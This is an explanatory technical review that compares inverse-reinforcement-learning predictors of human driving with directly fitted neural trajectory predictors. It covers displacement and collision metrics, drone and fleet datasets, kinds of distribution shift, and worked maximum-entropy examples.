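# How well learned models of human driving generalise to unseen situations: inferred preferences and directly fitted trajectories compared

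## What is being compared, and what counts as an unseen situation?

Trajectory prediction, also called motion forecasting, is the task of estimating where other road users will be over the next few seconds. An automated car needs it to pull out, merge or change lanes safely, because the safety of each move depends on what nearby drivers do next. Engineers train prediction models on recordings of real traffic on particular roads at particular hours, but the car will later drive on other roads and at other hours. In *Trends in Motion Prediction Toward Deployable and Generalizable Autonomy*, Wang, Lavoie and colleagues (2025) write that current methods often perform considerably worse in conditions such as unfamiliar road geometry, denser or thinner traffic, different driving norms and new regulations.

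A direct predictor of human driving is a neural network fitted to recorded trajectories. It takes in observed motion and a map and outputs future positions, without explicitly representing what the driver wants. A preference-based predictor uses the recordings to infer what drivers want, then works out which trajectory a driver with those preferences would choose. The inference step is called inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). It produces a reward function, a score for driving behaviour that the modelled driver is assumed to try to maximise. Some papers use a cost instead, which is the reward with its sign reversed. Hybrid predictors are neural networks that learn a reward together with the rest of the model and use it in training or prediction.

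Researchers infer drivers' preferences in the hope that these stay the same when the road changes. Whether they do, and whether that improves predictions, depends a good deal on what counts as a change and how the predictions are scored.

### The prediction task

The usual inputs are the vehicle's recent track, often sampled ten times a second, the tracks of nearby road users, and a detailed map of lanes, signs and crossings. The output is a list of future positions. *Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Vehicles* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this scenario-based forecasting, to distinguish it from methods that start from raw camera images or laser scans.

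A driver approaching a junction may turn left, turn right or stop, so most models return several candidate trajectories, each with a probability. *MotionLM* (2023) describes the prediction contest run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, in which a model is given one second of motion and must predict the next eight seconds, with six candidates per vehicle.

### A car nears a stop sign

Sun, Jia and Dragan (2021), in *On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning*, use the example of a braking car to contrast the two families. A network trained to reproduce recorded trajectories can learn that cars with lit brake lights slow down, a rule that works almost every time in the training data. But the rule applies only after the driver has begun to brake, and it leaves out the reason for braking, the stop sign or the traffic ahead.

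A preference-based predictor instead starts from the assumption that drivers want to make progress, avoid collisions and obey stop signs, and it estimates from the recordings how much weight they give each goal. A planner then searches for the trajectory that scores best under those weights. If a stop sign is coming up, the best-scoring trajectory slows down, whether or not any brake light is on.

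The brake light example illustrates a mechanism, but Sun and colleagues did not measure brake lights. The tracks in Waymo's public recordings, for instance, include position, size, heading and velocity but not lights, so the nearest equivalent would be a slight drop in speed. The mechanism is known from imitation learning, where a model learns to drive by copying a person. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a model that can see the brake indicator on its own dashboard. It learns to brake when the indicator is on, which fits the training data well but is useless on the road, because the indicator is an effect of braking. A model that cannot see the indicator drives better.

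Sun and colleagues acknowledge that preference-based prediction requires someone to choose in advance which features enter the reward. A feature is a measured property of a trajectory, such as speed error or closeness to other cars. The chosen features may not capture how people actually drive. People may mind a frontal collision more than a side one, misjudge a gap, or care about something nobody thought to include. A planner that optimises only a few chosen features will then predict more orderly driving than real drivers produce. A direct predictor can learn such quirks from data without anyone specifying them.

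### Measuring the error

Suppose a car travels at 10 metres per second and brakes steadily for a stop line 25 metres ahead. A predictor that does not account for the stop sign forecasts that the car will continue at 10 metres per second.

| Time | Actual position | Predicted position | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 9 m | 10 m | 1 m |
| 2 s | 16 m | 20 m | 4 m |
| 3 s | 21 m | 30 m | 9 m |

The average displacement error (ADE) is the mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the prediction period, here (1 + 4 + 9) / 3, or about 4.7 metres. The final displacement error (FDE) is the distance at the last step, 9 metres. Neither measure shows that the predicted car is by then 5 metres beyond the stop line and inside the junction.

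When a model returns several candidates, benchmarks usually score only the best one. minADE6 and minFDE6 are the smallest ADE and FDE among six candidates. If the predictor above also offered a trajectory that brakes a little late and reaches 9, 16.5 and 22.5 metres, the errors for that trajectory would be 0, 0.5 and 1.5 metres. minADE would drop to about 0.7 metres and minFDE to 1.5, even if the predictor gave that candidate a 5% probability and running the sign the other 95%. Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, also report BrierFDE, which adds a penalty of (1 − p)², where p is the probability of the best candidate. Here BrierFDE would be 2.4 metres, which still seems lenient when the model gave a 95% probability to the car not stopping.

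The miss rate is the share of cases in which no candidate trajectory comes within a set distance of the true one. The threshold is often 2 metres at the final step, but Waymo's benchmark defines a match differently, so miss rates from different benchmarks are not comparable.

All of these metrics treat a vehicle as a point, so a prediction can have a small ADE and still include a crash. If a car passes a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare, a prediction shifted half a metre towards the van has an ADE of 0.5 metres, which is excellent by the standards of the field, but in that prediction the car hits the van. A prediction that places the car 3 metres too far along an empty lane has six times the error but would not mislead anyone about a collision.

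Some benchmarks therefore add a collision rate. Navarro and colleagues count the cases in which a predicted trajectory comes within 0.25 metres of another road user's actual path. They trained a deliberately crude network that receives only the target's own past track, with no map and no other traffic, and compared it with four transformers, the type of network that now dominates prediction. On an ordinary test set, the crude network had a minFDE6 of 10.7 metres and a collision rate of 4.6%. Wayformer, the most accurate of the transformers, cut the error to 2.3 metres, but its collision rate was higher, at 6.1%. Two of the other transformers also had higher collision rates than the crude network, while AutoBot, the smallest, had an error of 2.5 metres and a collision rate of 1.6%. A path that is ten metres off can miss everyone by luck, so the collision rate has to be read alongside displacement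 error, but many papers report only displacement error. The omission matters for comparing the two families, because a preference-based predictor typically has collision avoidance written into its reward, and displacement error is a poor measure of it.

Scores of this kind are also limited because comparing predictions with a recording is open-loop testing, in which the recorded traffic stays the same whatever the model predicts. In closed-loop testing, the model's output changes what happens next. For example, an automated car pulls out because it predicts that another driver will yield, and the other driver has to respond. Errors can then lead to further errors. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes a common case in self-driving, in which a car that has begun to brake keeps braking because past actions were such a good guide to future ones in its training data. Wang and colleagues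 criticise the standard benchmarks for being open-loop and warn that a better prediction score does not necessarily make the whole system drive better. Sun and colleagues did not study how their predictions would affect a car's planning.

### The recordings

Eight public datasets recur in this research, and five of them were recorded mainly by drone. *INTERACTION Dataset* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2019) covers roundabouts, merges and junctions without traffic lights in the United States, China, Germany and Bulgaria. Its recordings were made at busy sites during rush hour so that drivers had to negotiate. *The highD Dataset* (Krajewski, Bock and colleagues, 2018) contains 110,000 vehicles recorded over 16.5 hours at six places on German motorways. Its urban successor, *The inD Dataset* (2019), covers more than 11,500 road users at four German intersections. The rounD dataset covers 13,746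 road users at three German roundabouts, and exiD contains about 69,000 trajectories from motorway entries and exits (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2025, *DRIFT open dataset*).

The remaining three come from sensors on moving cars. The prediction benchmark in *Argoverse* (2019) has some 324,000 five-second sequences from Pittsburgh and Miami, selected for varied behaviour from a thousand hours of fleet logs. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019) contains 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, with the full set of camera, radar and laser data. The largest by distance covered is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. *Large Scale Interactive Motion Forecasting for Autonomous Driving* (Ettinger, Cheng and colleagues, 2021) reports that it has more than 100,000 scenes and 570 hours on 1,750 km of road in six US cities.

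Drone footage captures every vehicle that might influence a driver, but only at a handful of sites. A fleet of cars records driving in many places, but often misses the vehicle that made someone brake. Zhan and colleagues add that a fleet may record a given spot too rarely to show the range of driver behaviour there.

### Five ways for a situation to be new

A distribution shift is a difference between the situations a model trained on and those it faces in a test. A test situation that the training data cover poorly or not at all is out-of-distribution. These terms cover quite different problems, which are easier to separate by looking at the parts of a driver model. *A Taxonomy and Review of Algorithms for Modeling and Predicting Human Driver Behavior* (Brown, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer, 2020) reviews 200 such models and describes four parts. A driver observes the surroundings, updates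 an internal state (goals, habits, a mental picture of the traffic), and picks an action by some policy; the vehicle then moves according to its dynamics. Every driver model makes assumptions about all four, explicitly or implicitly.

The most obvious shift is a new road layout, such as a roundabout exit that never appears in training. The drivers and cars are the same, so the dynamics and what drivers want should not change. The policy may fail if the model has in effect tied it to particular places ("cars here bear right"). Assumptions about where drivers might be heading may also fail. Preference-based predictors often need a reference path, the line along the road that the model expects the vehicle to follow, and on a new road somebody has to supply it. Sun and colleagues gave both of their predictors the true path, so neither had to guess the exit. They concede that their shifts are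 less drastic than they sound.

A new traffic mix or a rare event can make a model's predictions worse even on a road that its training data covers well. Such changes test how well the model captures what drivers notice, their internal state, and how they respond to each other. Zhan and colleagues filmed junctions where a driver without right of way may wait for minutes, with a queue honking behind, before forcing a way in. A model trained on light traffic has no examples of that impatience, and a preference-based model has the same problem if its reward has no term for time spent waiting. Replacing cars with trucks would also change the dynamics, which Brown and colleagues think engineers can often model accurately.

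Input can also be corrupted. The drivers do nothing unusual, but the automated car has a noisy position or the wrong speed for a vehicle, or cannot see it because it is hidden. Everything else in the model depends on these estimates, so a planner that starts from the wrong speed will plan the wrong trajectory. Public recordings understate this problem. Ettinger and colleagues labelled the Waymo data with an offline system that used later frames as well as earlier ones, so models are trained and tested on cleaner tracks than a car has in real time.

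Drivers who behave differently are a harder case, especially for preference-based models. Zhan and colleagues included three roundabouts, in the US, Germany and China, because they expected driving culture to differ even though the nominal rule is the same (yield to traffic already in the roundabout). If drivers in one country accept smaller gaps than drivers in another, the reward weights learned in one country will be wrong in the other, so inferring preferences offers no obvious protection.

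The last kind of shift arises when human drivers react to a car that behaves in a new way. For example, drivers may learn to cut in front of a car that always yields. This changes how they expect traffic to behave, and therefore their policy, but recordings of human traffic do not show the change. Drone footage is especially uninformative here because the drivers it records do not know they are being measured. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) notes that a measurement car with a conspicuous laser scanner on its roof might influence the vehicles around it, which is a flaw when the aim is to record natural driving. Testing for this shift requires a closed loop, with either real people or simulated drivers whose reactions there is reason to trust.

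In practice, a change of location often brings several of these at once. A model trained in Boston and used in Singapore has to handle new junctions, different driving customs and traffic on the left.

### Why a random held-out split is not a test of shift

The standard way to check a learned model is to test it on a randomly held-back part of the data. This catches a model that has memorised individual trajectories, but it does not test unseen situations, because the held-back examples come from the same roads, hours and drivers as the rest. The rounD dataset, for example, covers three roundabouts, and a random split puts all three in the training set. The few novel cases that remain in the test data have little effect on average scores because, as Ettinger and colleagues point out, vehicles mostly drive straight at a constant speed.

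Navarro and colleagues measured how much the choice of split matters by retraining the same five models on different divisions of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. With a random split, minFDE6 was on average 0.6% worse on the test set than on the validation set, which resembles the training data. When they held out the scenes with the most irrelevant road users and deleted those road users at test time, which should make no difference, the error rose by 21%. It rose by 11% when they held out the most safety-critical scenes, and by 13% when they held out unusual road layouts, even though those roads were mostly straight corridors and simpler than the training ones. On these roads, the error of the crude network without a map fell by about 5%, while all four transformers got worse. They trained each model only once per split, so small differences between models mean little, but the gap between random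 and deliberate splits is too large to be due to chance in training.

Test data can also leak into training when cars record the same streets repeatedly. *Localization Is All You Evaluate* (Lilja and colleagues, 2023) found that about 80% of nuScenes validation samples and 85% of test samples lie within 5 metres of a training sample. For Argoverse 2, the successor to Argoverse, the figures are 45% and 42%; the original Argoverse keeps its training and test areas apart. *Don't Test Where You Trained* (Poh, Rösch and Stiller, 2026) measured how such overlap affects driving scores on NAVSIM, a benchmark for systems that plan the car's own path from its sensors, where 89.6% of test scenes lie within 4 metres of a training scene. When three planners were retrained on a split with almost no overlap, their scores on places new to them fell by 3.4 to 6.1 points out of 100, compared with 1.5 for a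 baseline that cannot see its surroundings. For one planner, the gap was 6.9 points where a drive in the original training set had passed the same spot and 0.7 elsewhere. The models had apparently memorised the places so well that some drew roads no camera could see.

These were mapping and planning systems. A trajectory predictor that receives the map as an input benefits less from memorising it, but could still memorise how people tend to drive at a given junction, which does not transfer to other junctions.

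A fair comparison also needs the absolute error of both models on the same unseen cases, because the percentage loss in performance is not enough to judge by. Navarro and colleagues warn that a weak predictor may degrade little under shift simply because it was already inaccurate. Their crude network's performance fell less than the transformers' on every deliberate split, but it was still far less accurate than any of them. A preference-based predictor that starts with a larger error on familiar roads can look stable for the same reason.

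## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn recorded driving into predictions?

In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) posed the problem of inferring a reward function from optimal behaviour, and characterised all the reward functions under which that behaviour is optimal. There are usually many, including one that is zero everywhere, so every later method needs a rule for choosing among them.

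### From a driving simulator to taxi routes

Driving was an early test case for inverse reinforcement learning. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) remarked that they could drive competently but could not write down how a good driver trades off speed, following distance and choice of lane. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and tried to learn the weights from a demonstration.

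Their algorithm alternates between two steps. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator outscores every policy found so far by the widest margin, then computes the best policy for those weights. It stops when a learned policy, or a mixture of them, has nearly the same average features as the demonstrator. The learned driving then scores about as well as the demonstrator's under the true weights, even if the algorithm never finds them.

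Abbeel and Ng tested inverse reinforcement learning in a simple motorway simulator, where one of them drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The features recorded the car's lane and its distance to the nearest car in that lane. In the style that aimed to hit as many cars as possible, the collision feature averaged 0.117 for the human and 0.133 for the learned policy. In the polite style, it averaged zero for the human and 0.0001 for the policy. For each style, a person still had to inspect the 30 or so policies that the algorithm produced and pick one.

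A list of policies is awkward for prediction, which needs a probability for each thing a driver might do. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues also pointed out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2008) that real drivers don't act optimally, so many different mixtures of policies can match the same average features. They chose the probability distribution over paths that matches the recorded features and is otherwise spread as evenly as possible.

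They tested it on the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks. After discarding about 30% of some 13,000 trips as too short, too circular or too noisy, they trained on a fifth of the rest. Each route had 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns. The most likely route under the learned weights, given the start and destination, shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. The gain is modest, and predicting which streets a driver will choose is a much coarser problem than predicting a car's position every tenth of a second. But most preference-based predictors in this field use the same mathematics.

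### The maximum-entropy model

Write ξ for a trajectory and f(ξ) for its list of features. The reward is a weighted sum:

R(ξ) = θ · f(ξ) = θ₁f₁(ξ) + θ₂f₂(ξ) + …

The method has to learn the weights θ. The model must then assign a probability P(ξ) to every trajectory ξ the driver could have taken. These probabilities must add up to 1, and the average features under P must equal the average features in the recordings. Many distributions satisfy both conditions, and the maximum-entropy rule picks the one with the largest entropy, −Σ P(ξ) log P(ξ), which comes closest to treating all trajectories as equally likely.

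This is a standard constrained maximisation. Attach a multiplier to each condition, differentiate with respect to P(ξ), and set the result to zero. What comes out is log P(ξ) = θ · f(ξ) + constant, where the weights θ are the multipliers on the feature conditions. Taking exponentials gives the form that driving papers use:

P(ξ) = exp(βR(ξ)) / Z, where Z = Σ exp(βR(ξ′)) over all possible trajectories ξ′

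Z is the normalising sum (an integral when trajectories are continuous), also called the partition function. The constant β sets how reliably drivers choose the best option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and when β is large they almost always take the best option. Doubling β has the same effect as doubling every weight, so *Efficient Sampling-Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2020) sets it to 1. One extra unit of reward then makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely.

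The formula describes people as noisily rational: drivers often make mistakes that matter little to them, but rarely make ones that matter a lot. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) add in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* that the formula holds in this exact form only in a deterministic world, where the present state and the chosen action fix the next state. The driving models discussed here treat a car's motion as deterministic.

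To learn the weights, the method makes the recorded trajectories as probable as possible. For one recording, log P(ξ) = βR(ξ) − log Z, and its derivative with respect to the weights is

β × (f(ξ) − Σ P(ξ′) f(ξ′))

or the observed features minus the features that the model expects. If drivers kept larger gaps than the model expects, the weight on gap size goes up. The updates stop when the two agree on average, which is Abbeel and Ng's matching condition again. With a reward that is a weighted sum, and a Z that can be computed exactly, the search cannot get stuck on a false peak.

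### One update by hand

Suppose a driver comes up behind a slower car and can brake, coast or keep speed. Each option has two features, the speed lost and the closeness to the car ahead. The driver wants to keep both low, so the reward is minus their weighted sum. Both weights and β start at 1.

| Option | Speed loss | Closeness | Reward at the start | Probability at the start | Probability after one update |
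|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0.42 | 0.83 |
| Coast | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.42 | 0.16 |
| Keep speed | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.16 | under 0.01 |

The normalising sum is exp(−2) + exp(−2) + exp(−3), or about 0.32, and dividing each term by it gives the starting probabilities. Under those probabilities, the model's average speed loss is 1.27 and its average closeness is 0.89.

Suppose a recording shows a driver who brakes, with a speed loss of 2 and a closeness of 0. Because the reward has a minus sign, each weight changes by the expected value of its feature minus the observed value. With a step of size 1, the weight on speed loss becomes 1 + (1.27 − 2) = 0.27, and the weight on closeness becomes 1 + (0.89 − 0) = 1.89. This driver gave up more speed than the model predicted in order to stay further back, so the model now penalises lost speed less and closeness more. The probability of braking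 doubles to 0.83.

Repeating the update on this single recording would never converge, because the features match exactly only if braking has probability 1, which no finite weights can produce. By the third update the weight on speed loss has dropped slightly below zero, which means the modelled driver prefers to lose speed. A mix of recordings in which some drivers brake, some coast and some keep their speed would fix both weights at finite values. Wu and colleagues also add a penalty on the total size of the weights.

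### What goes into the reward

Real driving models use perhaps four to seven features. The table compares Wu and colleagues' reward with the one Sun and colleagues gave their preference-based predictor. Jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

| Concern | Sun and colleagues | Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Squared difference from the speed limit | The same |
| Comfort | Squared acceleration, squared jerk | Squared acceleration along and across the direction of travel, squared jerk |
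| Distance to others | A penalty that rises steeply within about a car's length or width | Two penalties based on how near a conflict the cars will come in the next second if both hold their speed |
| Following | Squared difference from the gap that a standard car-following formula recommends | – |
| Goal | Squared distance to a short-term goal, such as a stop sign | – |

The learned weights depend partly on how the features were scaled, so they are not a direct measure of what drivers care about. Wu and colleagues divided each feature by its largest value in the dataset, which makes each weight depend on the most extreme moment in the recordings. For drivers crossing a roundabout without interference, they report weights of 1 for acceleration along the road, 0.36 for jerk, 0.14 for speed and 0.001 for sideways acceleration, and they conclude that people care most about acceleration along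 the road. Applying these weights to a new road requires using the same scaling constants.

The fitted weights also describe an average, because Wu and colleagues assume that every driver in the recordings has roughly the same reward and keeps it throughout. If half the drivers are cautious and half are pushy, the weights may match neither group well.

### Handling the normalising sum

The example had three options, so Z was easy to compute. A real driver can follow any smooth combination of steering and speed, and Z covers all of them. *Diversity in Action* (2020), which models several interacting drivers at once, calls computing Z "the most daunting task" in maximum-entropy IRL for continuous problems. The approximation used for Z determines which alternatives the recorded trajectory is compared with, and therefore what the weights mean.

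Wu and colleagues generate a set of feasible trajectories for each recording and sum exp(βR) over the set. Their sampler starts with rough collision-free paths and smooths each one by simulating a car that steers towards a point further along the path. For each path, it then computes the fastest speed profile that physical limits allow and samples curves around that profile. Where two cars approach the same point, it does this once for yielding and once for going first.

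Uneven sampling would distort the sum. If the sampler in the earlier example returned ten nearly identical coasting trajectories and one braking trajectory, coasting would get ten times the probability of braking even though both have the same reward. Wu and colleagues therefore divide the feature space into bins and resample so that each bin holds about the same number of trajectories. This raised the log-likelihood of unseen test trajectories from −259 to −239 in free driving and from −557 to −516 in merging traffic. The position error fell in free driving but not in merging, so the correction seems to improve the probabilities more than the single best guess.

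The method is fast because the samples do not depend on the weights, so the sampler runs only once, which takes about a minute. Training took 5 or 6 minutes in total, on 80 single trajectories and 150 interacting pairs. A cruder approximation replaces the whole sum with its largest term, the best trajectory under the current weights. In the same tests, this took 30 hours for free driving and 21 for merging, because the best trajectory changes with every update and must be solved for again.

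The sampler adds its own assumptions. Every path it generates avoids collisions, so training only has to separate human trajectories from other safe ones, and part of the model's collision avoidance comes from the sampler rather than the learned weights. The generated paths also share the recorded trajectory's start and end conditions. The end conditions are known in a recording, but they have to be supplied or guessed when predicting on the road.

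**A local approximation.** Levine and Koltun (2012), in *Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples*, avoid generating alternatives altogether. They approximate the reward near the recorded trajectory by a quadratic function, using its slope and curvature there. The exponential of a downward-curving quadratic is a Gaussian bell curve, and its integral has a known formula. If u is the recorded sequence of pedal and steering actions, g the slope of the total reward at u, and H the matrix of second derivatives, the log-likelihood is approximately

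½ gᵀH⁻¹g + ½ log|−H| − (d/2) log 2π

where d is the number of action values in the sequence. At a peak H is negative, so the term with g is a penalty. It equals the amount of reward by which the recorded driver fell short of the top of the fitted quadratic. The term with log|−H| favours a sharp peak, one where small deviations would have cost the driver a lot. Training thus looks for weights that put the recorded trajectory close to the top of a steep hill.

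Levine and Koltun's method requires the driver to be only locally optimal. They give the example of someone who takes every turn perfectly on a route that is longer than necessary. A method that assumes global optimality would have to explain the detour, while theirs can ignore it. However, the features must be smooth because the method uses their derivatives, and the weights reflect nothing about alternatives far from the recording. This second limitation seems serious for driving. When a driver yields at a merge, the most informative alternative is going first, but that is a separate local optimum of the reward, and the approximation compares the recorded yielding only with slightly different ways of yielding.

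Levine and Koltun tested the method on people driving in a simulator in three styles, using a more flexible reward than a weighted sum. In drives kept out of training, the learned driver averaged 158.1 km/h for the aggressive style and the human 158.2. The match was worse for the tailgating style, where the learned driver averaged 97.5 km/h and the human 115.3, although the learned driver spent most of its time close behind other cars. *Energy-Based Continuous Inverse Optimal Control* (2019) questions the accuracy of the local approximation when the cost function is complicated. It returns to sampling trajectories, by repeatedly adjusting a candidate towards lower cost and adding random noise. Wu and colleagues found the local approximation sensitive to noisy data and to the choice of features, and training it took them 60 to 90 minutes. They were timing a rival to their own method, so the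 exact ratio of training times deserves some caution.

**Value iteration on a grid.** If the driver moves between a limited number of places, Z can be computed without approximation. Ziebart and colleagues did this for Pittsburgh's 300,000 road segments with a procedure that works backwards from the destination. Pei, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *GoIRL*, a hybrid predictor, apply the idea to a grid of cells around the target vehicle. A neural network reads the map and the traffic and assigns a reward to each cell, so nobody has to choose features by hand. From each cell the vehicle can move to one of eight neighbours or stop. The algorithm then repeats two calculations until they settle:

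Q(s, a) = R(s) + V(s′)

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a)) over all actions a

Here s is a cell, a is an action, s′ is the cell that a leads to, Q is the value of taking a in s, and V is the value of being in s. The probability of taking a in s is exp(Q − V).

An ordinary planner would set V to the value of the best action, whereas the logarithm of the sum also depends on how many good continuations there are. Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three equally good routes, two of which share their first turn. A model that uses only the best continuation's value gives each first turn a probability of 50%, so the two routes that share a turn get 25% each and the third gets 50%. With the logarithm of the sum, each route gets a third, as the maximum-entropy formula requires.

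Training follows the same rule as before, with visits to cells in place of features. When recorded drivers pass through a cell more often than the model predicts, the network is adjusted to raise that cell's reward. This takes a lot of computation because the planning problem must be solved again after every change to the network. The computation also grows quickly as states become more detailed. A grid of 50 by 50 cells has 2,500 states, but adding 20 speeds and 36 headings would make 1.8 million. Pei and colleagues therefore plan on a coarse grid of positions only, using the learned reward to guide where the vehicle goes. They sample several plans, and directly fitted networks turn each one into a smooth trajectory with realistic timing.

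| Method | What the recorded trajectory competes with | What it relies on | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling (Wu and colleagues) | A fixed set of generated trajectories | A sampler that covers what drivers might do | Building the sampler; training takes minutes |
| Local approximation (Levine and Koltun) | Small variations on itself | Smooth features and a recording near a local peak | Second derivatives; 60 to 90 minutes in Wu and colleagues' tests |
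| Value iteration (Pei and colleagues) | All paths through a grid, up to a fixed length | A coarse grid, and networks that fill in speed and detail | Planning again after each update |

### Predicting on a new road

The weights stay fixed after training. When the automated car reaches a junction that the recordings did not cover, the predictor takes the other vehicle's current position and speed, along with the speed limit, lanes and stop signs from the new map. It then computes the same features for trajectories on that road and plans again.

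The three options from the worked example show the effect if the updated weights stay at 0.27 and 1.89 but the driver is on a different road with nobody ahead. Closeness is zero for all three options, so only speed loss affects their probabilities. The probability of keeping speed rises from under 0.01 to 0.43, and a planner would predict that option, although the only driver in the training data braked.

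Braking still has a probability of 0.25 on this empty road, which is too high. One recording made in traffic provides little evidence of how much drivers dislike losing speed when the road is clear. With the weights from the third update, which slightly reward losing speed, the model would rank braking first, so it would predict worse on the new road despite fitting its training data better than before.

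Sun and colleagues' predictor relies on the map for the shape of the road. It measures position as distance along the reference path and sideways offset from the lane centre, so the reward function does not distinguish a curved roundabout from a straight street. The predicted car follows the bend without the model having to learn anything about bends, but it will also follow a reference path that is wrong.

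The goal feature accounts for stop signs. The predictor checks whether a car driving at the speed limit would reach a stop sign within the prediction period. If so, the sign becomes the goal. Otherwise, the goal is the point the car would reach at that speed. The car in the earlier example is travelling at 10 metres per second with a stop line 25 metres ahead. If the speed limit is also 10 metres per second, the car would cover 30 metres in three seconds, so the stop line becomes the goal and the predicted car slows down. If the line were 35 metres ahead, the goal would be a point on the open road and this feature would not slow the car, though many drivers would have started to brake.

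Planning also loses information about how likely other trajectories are, because a planner returns only one. At the start of the worked example, braking and coasting were equally likely, but a planner would have to pick one. Sampling from P(ξ), as Pei and colleagues do with their grid plans, keeps several candidates and their probabilities. The planner's search can also stop at a trajectory that scores better than similar ones but worse than a very different one, making the prediction wrong even if the weights are right.

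### Predicting several cars at once

Calculating the closeness feature requires the future positions of the other cars, and those cars are reacting too. Sun and colleagues therefore predict the cars around the target one at a time, starting with the farthest, which they assume keeps its current speed. They use the car-following formula for cars that are following another car and the learned reward for the rest. They predict the target last, when predictions for its neighbours are available.

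This takes little compute because each car needs only one round of planning, but it mostly captures how neighbours affect the target, not how the target affects them. The neighbours' predictions are fixed before the target's trajectory is planned. If the target then pulls out, the procedure has no step for updating a neighbour's prediction to show it braking to let the target in.

When the automated car is choosing its own plan, it can instead assume that the human driver will best-respond to whatever it does. For each possible plan, the car inserts the plan into the features of the driver's learned reward and computes the trajectory that would score best for the driver. It then chooses the plan that leads to the outcome that scores best on its own objective. In the worked example, cutting in ahead of the driver would produce the closeness values in the table, and the driver's best response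 would be to brake. If the car stayed in its lane, closeness would remain at zero and the driver would do best to keep speed. The car can therefore work out that cutting in will open a gap, which a prediction made before it has chosen a plan cannot show.

The computation is heavier because each candidate plan now requires solving a separate planning problem. The assumptions about people are also stronger. A best-response model treats the driver's reaction as certain, whereas the maximum-entropy model gave a probability of about 0.17 that this driver would not brake. The best-response model also assumes that the driver already knows what the automated car is about to do, when a real driver may have seen only an indicator coming on.

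## How do models fitted directly to trajectories learn, and how much accuracy do they lose in unseen situations?

A model fitted directly to trajectories is trained by adjusting a network's parameters until its output resembles what recorded drivers did next. Anything it encodes about stop signs, gaps or impatience must come from that training.

### From a traffic scene to six futures

The network in *RetroMotion* (2025), which has 24 million parameters, is typical of recent designs. It receives the scene as polylines, or strings of connected points. A car's past is a string of positions, ten per second, and a lane marking is a string of points half a metre apart. For each road user it predicts, the network receives the 128 nearest pieces of the map and up to 48 surrounding tracks, all measured relative to that road user's position and heading. Two similar left turns in different cities therefore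 produce similar inputs. A small network then converts each polyline into a vector, a list of numbers that later layers can combine.

Attention is the step that combines them. From each vector the network computes three more: a query q, a key k and a value v. Element i of the scene then draws on element j with the weight

wᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d) / Σ exp(qᵢ · kₘ / √d), summed over all elements m

where d is the length of the query and key vectors. The new vector for i is the weighted sum of all the values. For a car waiting to merge, the weight might be 0.6 on an approaching car and 0.01 on a parked van. Training shapes these weights only indirectly, through whatever lowers the prediction error, and no step checks that they match what the driver was attending to.

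A decoder turns the result into six candidate trajectories for each road user, with confidences that add up to 1. Every predicted position also has a spread, so the output is a probability distribution over where the road user will be. The network outputs 16 coefficients of smooth waves for each coordinate instead of 80 separate positions, and this removes most of the physically impossible jitter. For two road users who interact, a second decoder exchanges information between their forecasts by attention and returns six futures for the pair.

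The recording contains only one future, so training needs a rule for comparing six candidates with it. Fitting a single trajectory by squared error would produce an average. If half the drivers at a fork end up 10 metres to the left and half 10 metres to the right, the average lies straight ahead, on the traffic island. *RetroMotion* follows MTR, a widely used predictor from 2022, in training only the candidate nearest to the recording. Simplified to one dimension, the loss is

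L = −log pₖ + Σ (|yₜ − μₖₜ| / σₜ + log 2σₜ), summed over time steps t

Here k is the nearest candidate, pₖ its confidence, μₖₜ its predicted position, yₜ the recorded position and σₜ the spread. The final term stops the network from lowering the loss by making the spread very large.

In the earlier example of the car that brakes for the stop line, with σ fixed at 1 metre, the candidate that brakes a little late is off by 0, 0.5 and 1.5 metres. With a confidence of 5%, it contributes 3.0 to the loss for the confidence and 2.0 for the positions, plus a constant. Training moves this candidate closer to the recording and raises its confidence. The candidate that drives through the stop line loses confidence, because the confidences must add up to 1, but this recording does not correct its predicted positions. The loss has no term for crossing a stop line or hitting another car, so it penalises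 such a trajectory only because the recorded driver did something else.

### The leading designs

Most of the strongest predictors share this kind of encoder but differ in how they generate future trajectories. MTR, its successor MTR++ and BeTopNet refine candidate trajectories that start from typical destinations. MotionLM builds trajectories one small movement at a time, much as a language model builds a sentence. MotionDiffuser starts from random trajectories and removes the noise in stages, which takes about 409 milliseconds, compared with 60 for RetroMotion's network.

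On Waymo's test for pairs of interacting road users, none of these models is best on every measure. QCNeXt has the lowest minFDE, at 1.68 metres, while MTR++ has the lowest rate of predicted overlaps with other road users, at 16.7%. Waymo's main ranking uses mean average precision, which rewards a model for giving high confidence to the candidate that matches the recording. The highest score in *RetroMotion*'s comparison is 0.252, from a combination of BeTopNet for cyclists and the paper's own networks for cars and pedestrians.

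Robustness studies have not caught up with the newer models in this ranking. Papers from 2026 still use MTR and the slightly later Wayformer as standard baselines, and there is much less evidence on how QCNeXt or BeTopNet perform in unfamiliar situations.

### Shortcuts that hold only in the training data

A network fitted directly to trajectories will use any regularity that lowers its training error, whether or not it relates to why drivers act as they do. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* formalises this problem. Only some inputs cause the driver's action, but others, such as the dashboard brake indicator, can still correlate with it because the previous situation and action influence all the inputs. These correlations persist in held-back recordings from the same source, so testing on those recordings does not reveal the problem.

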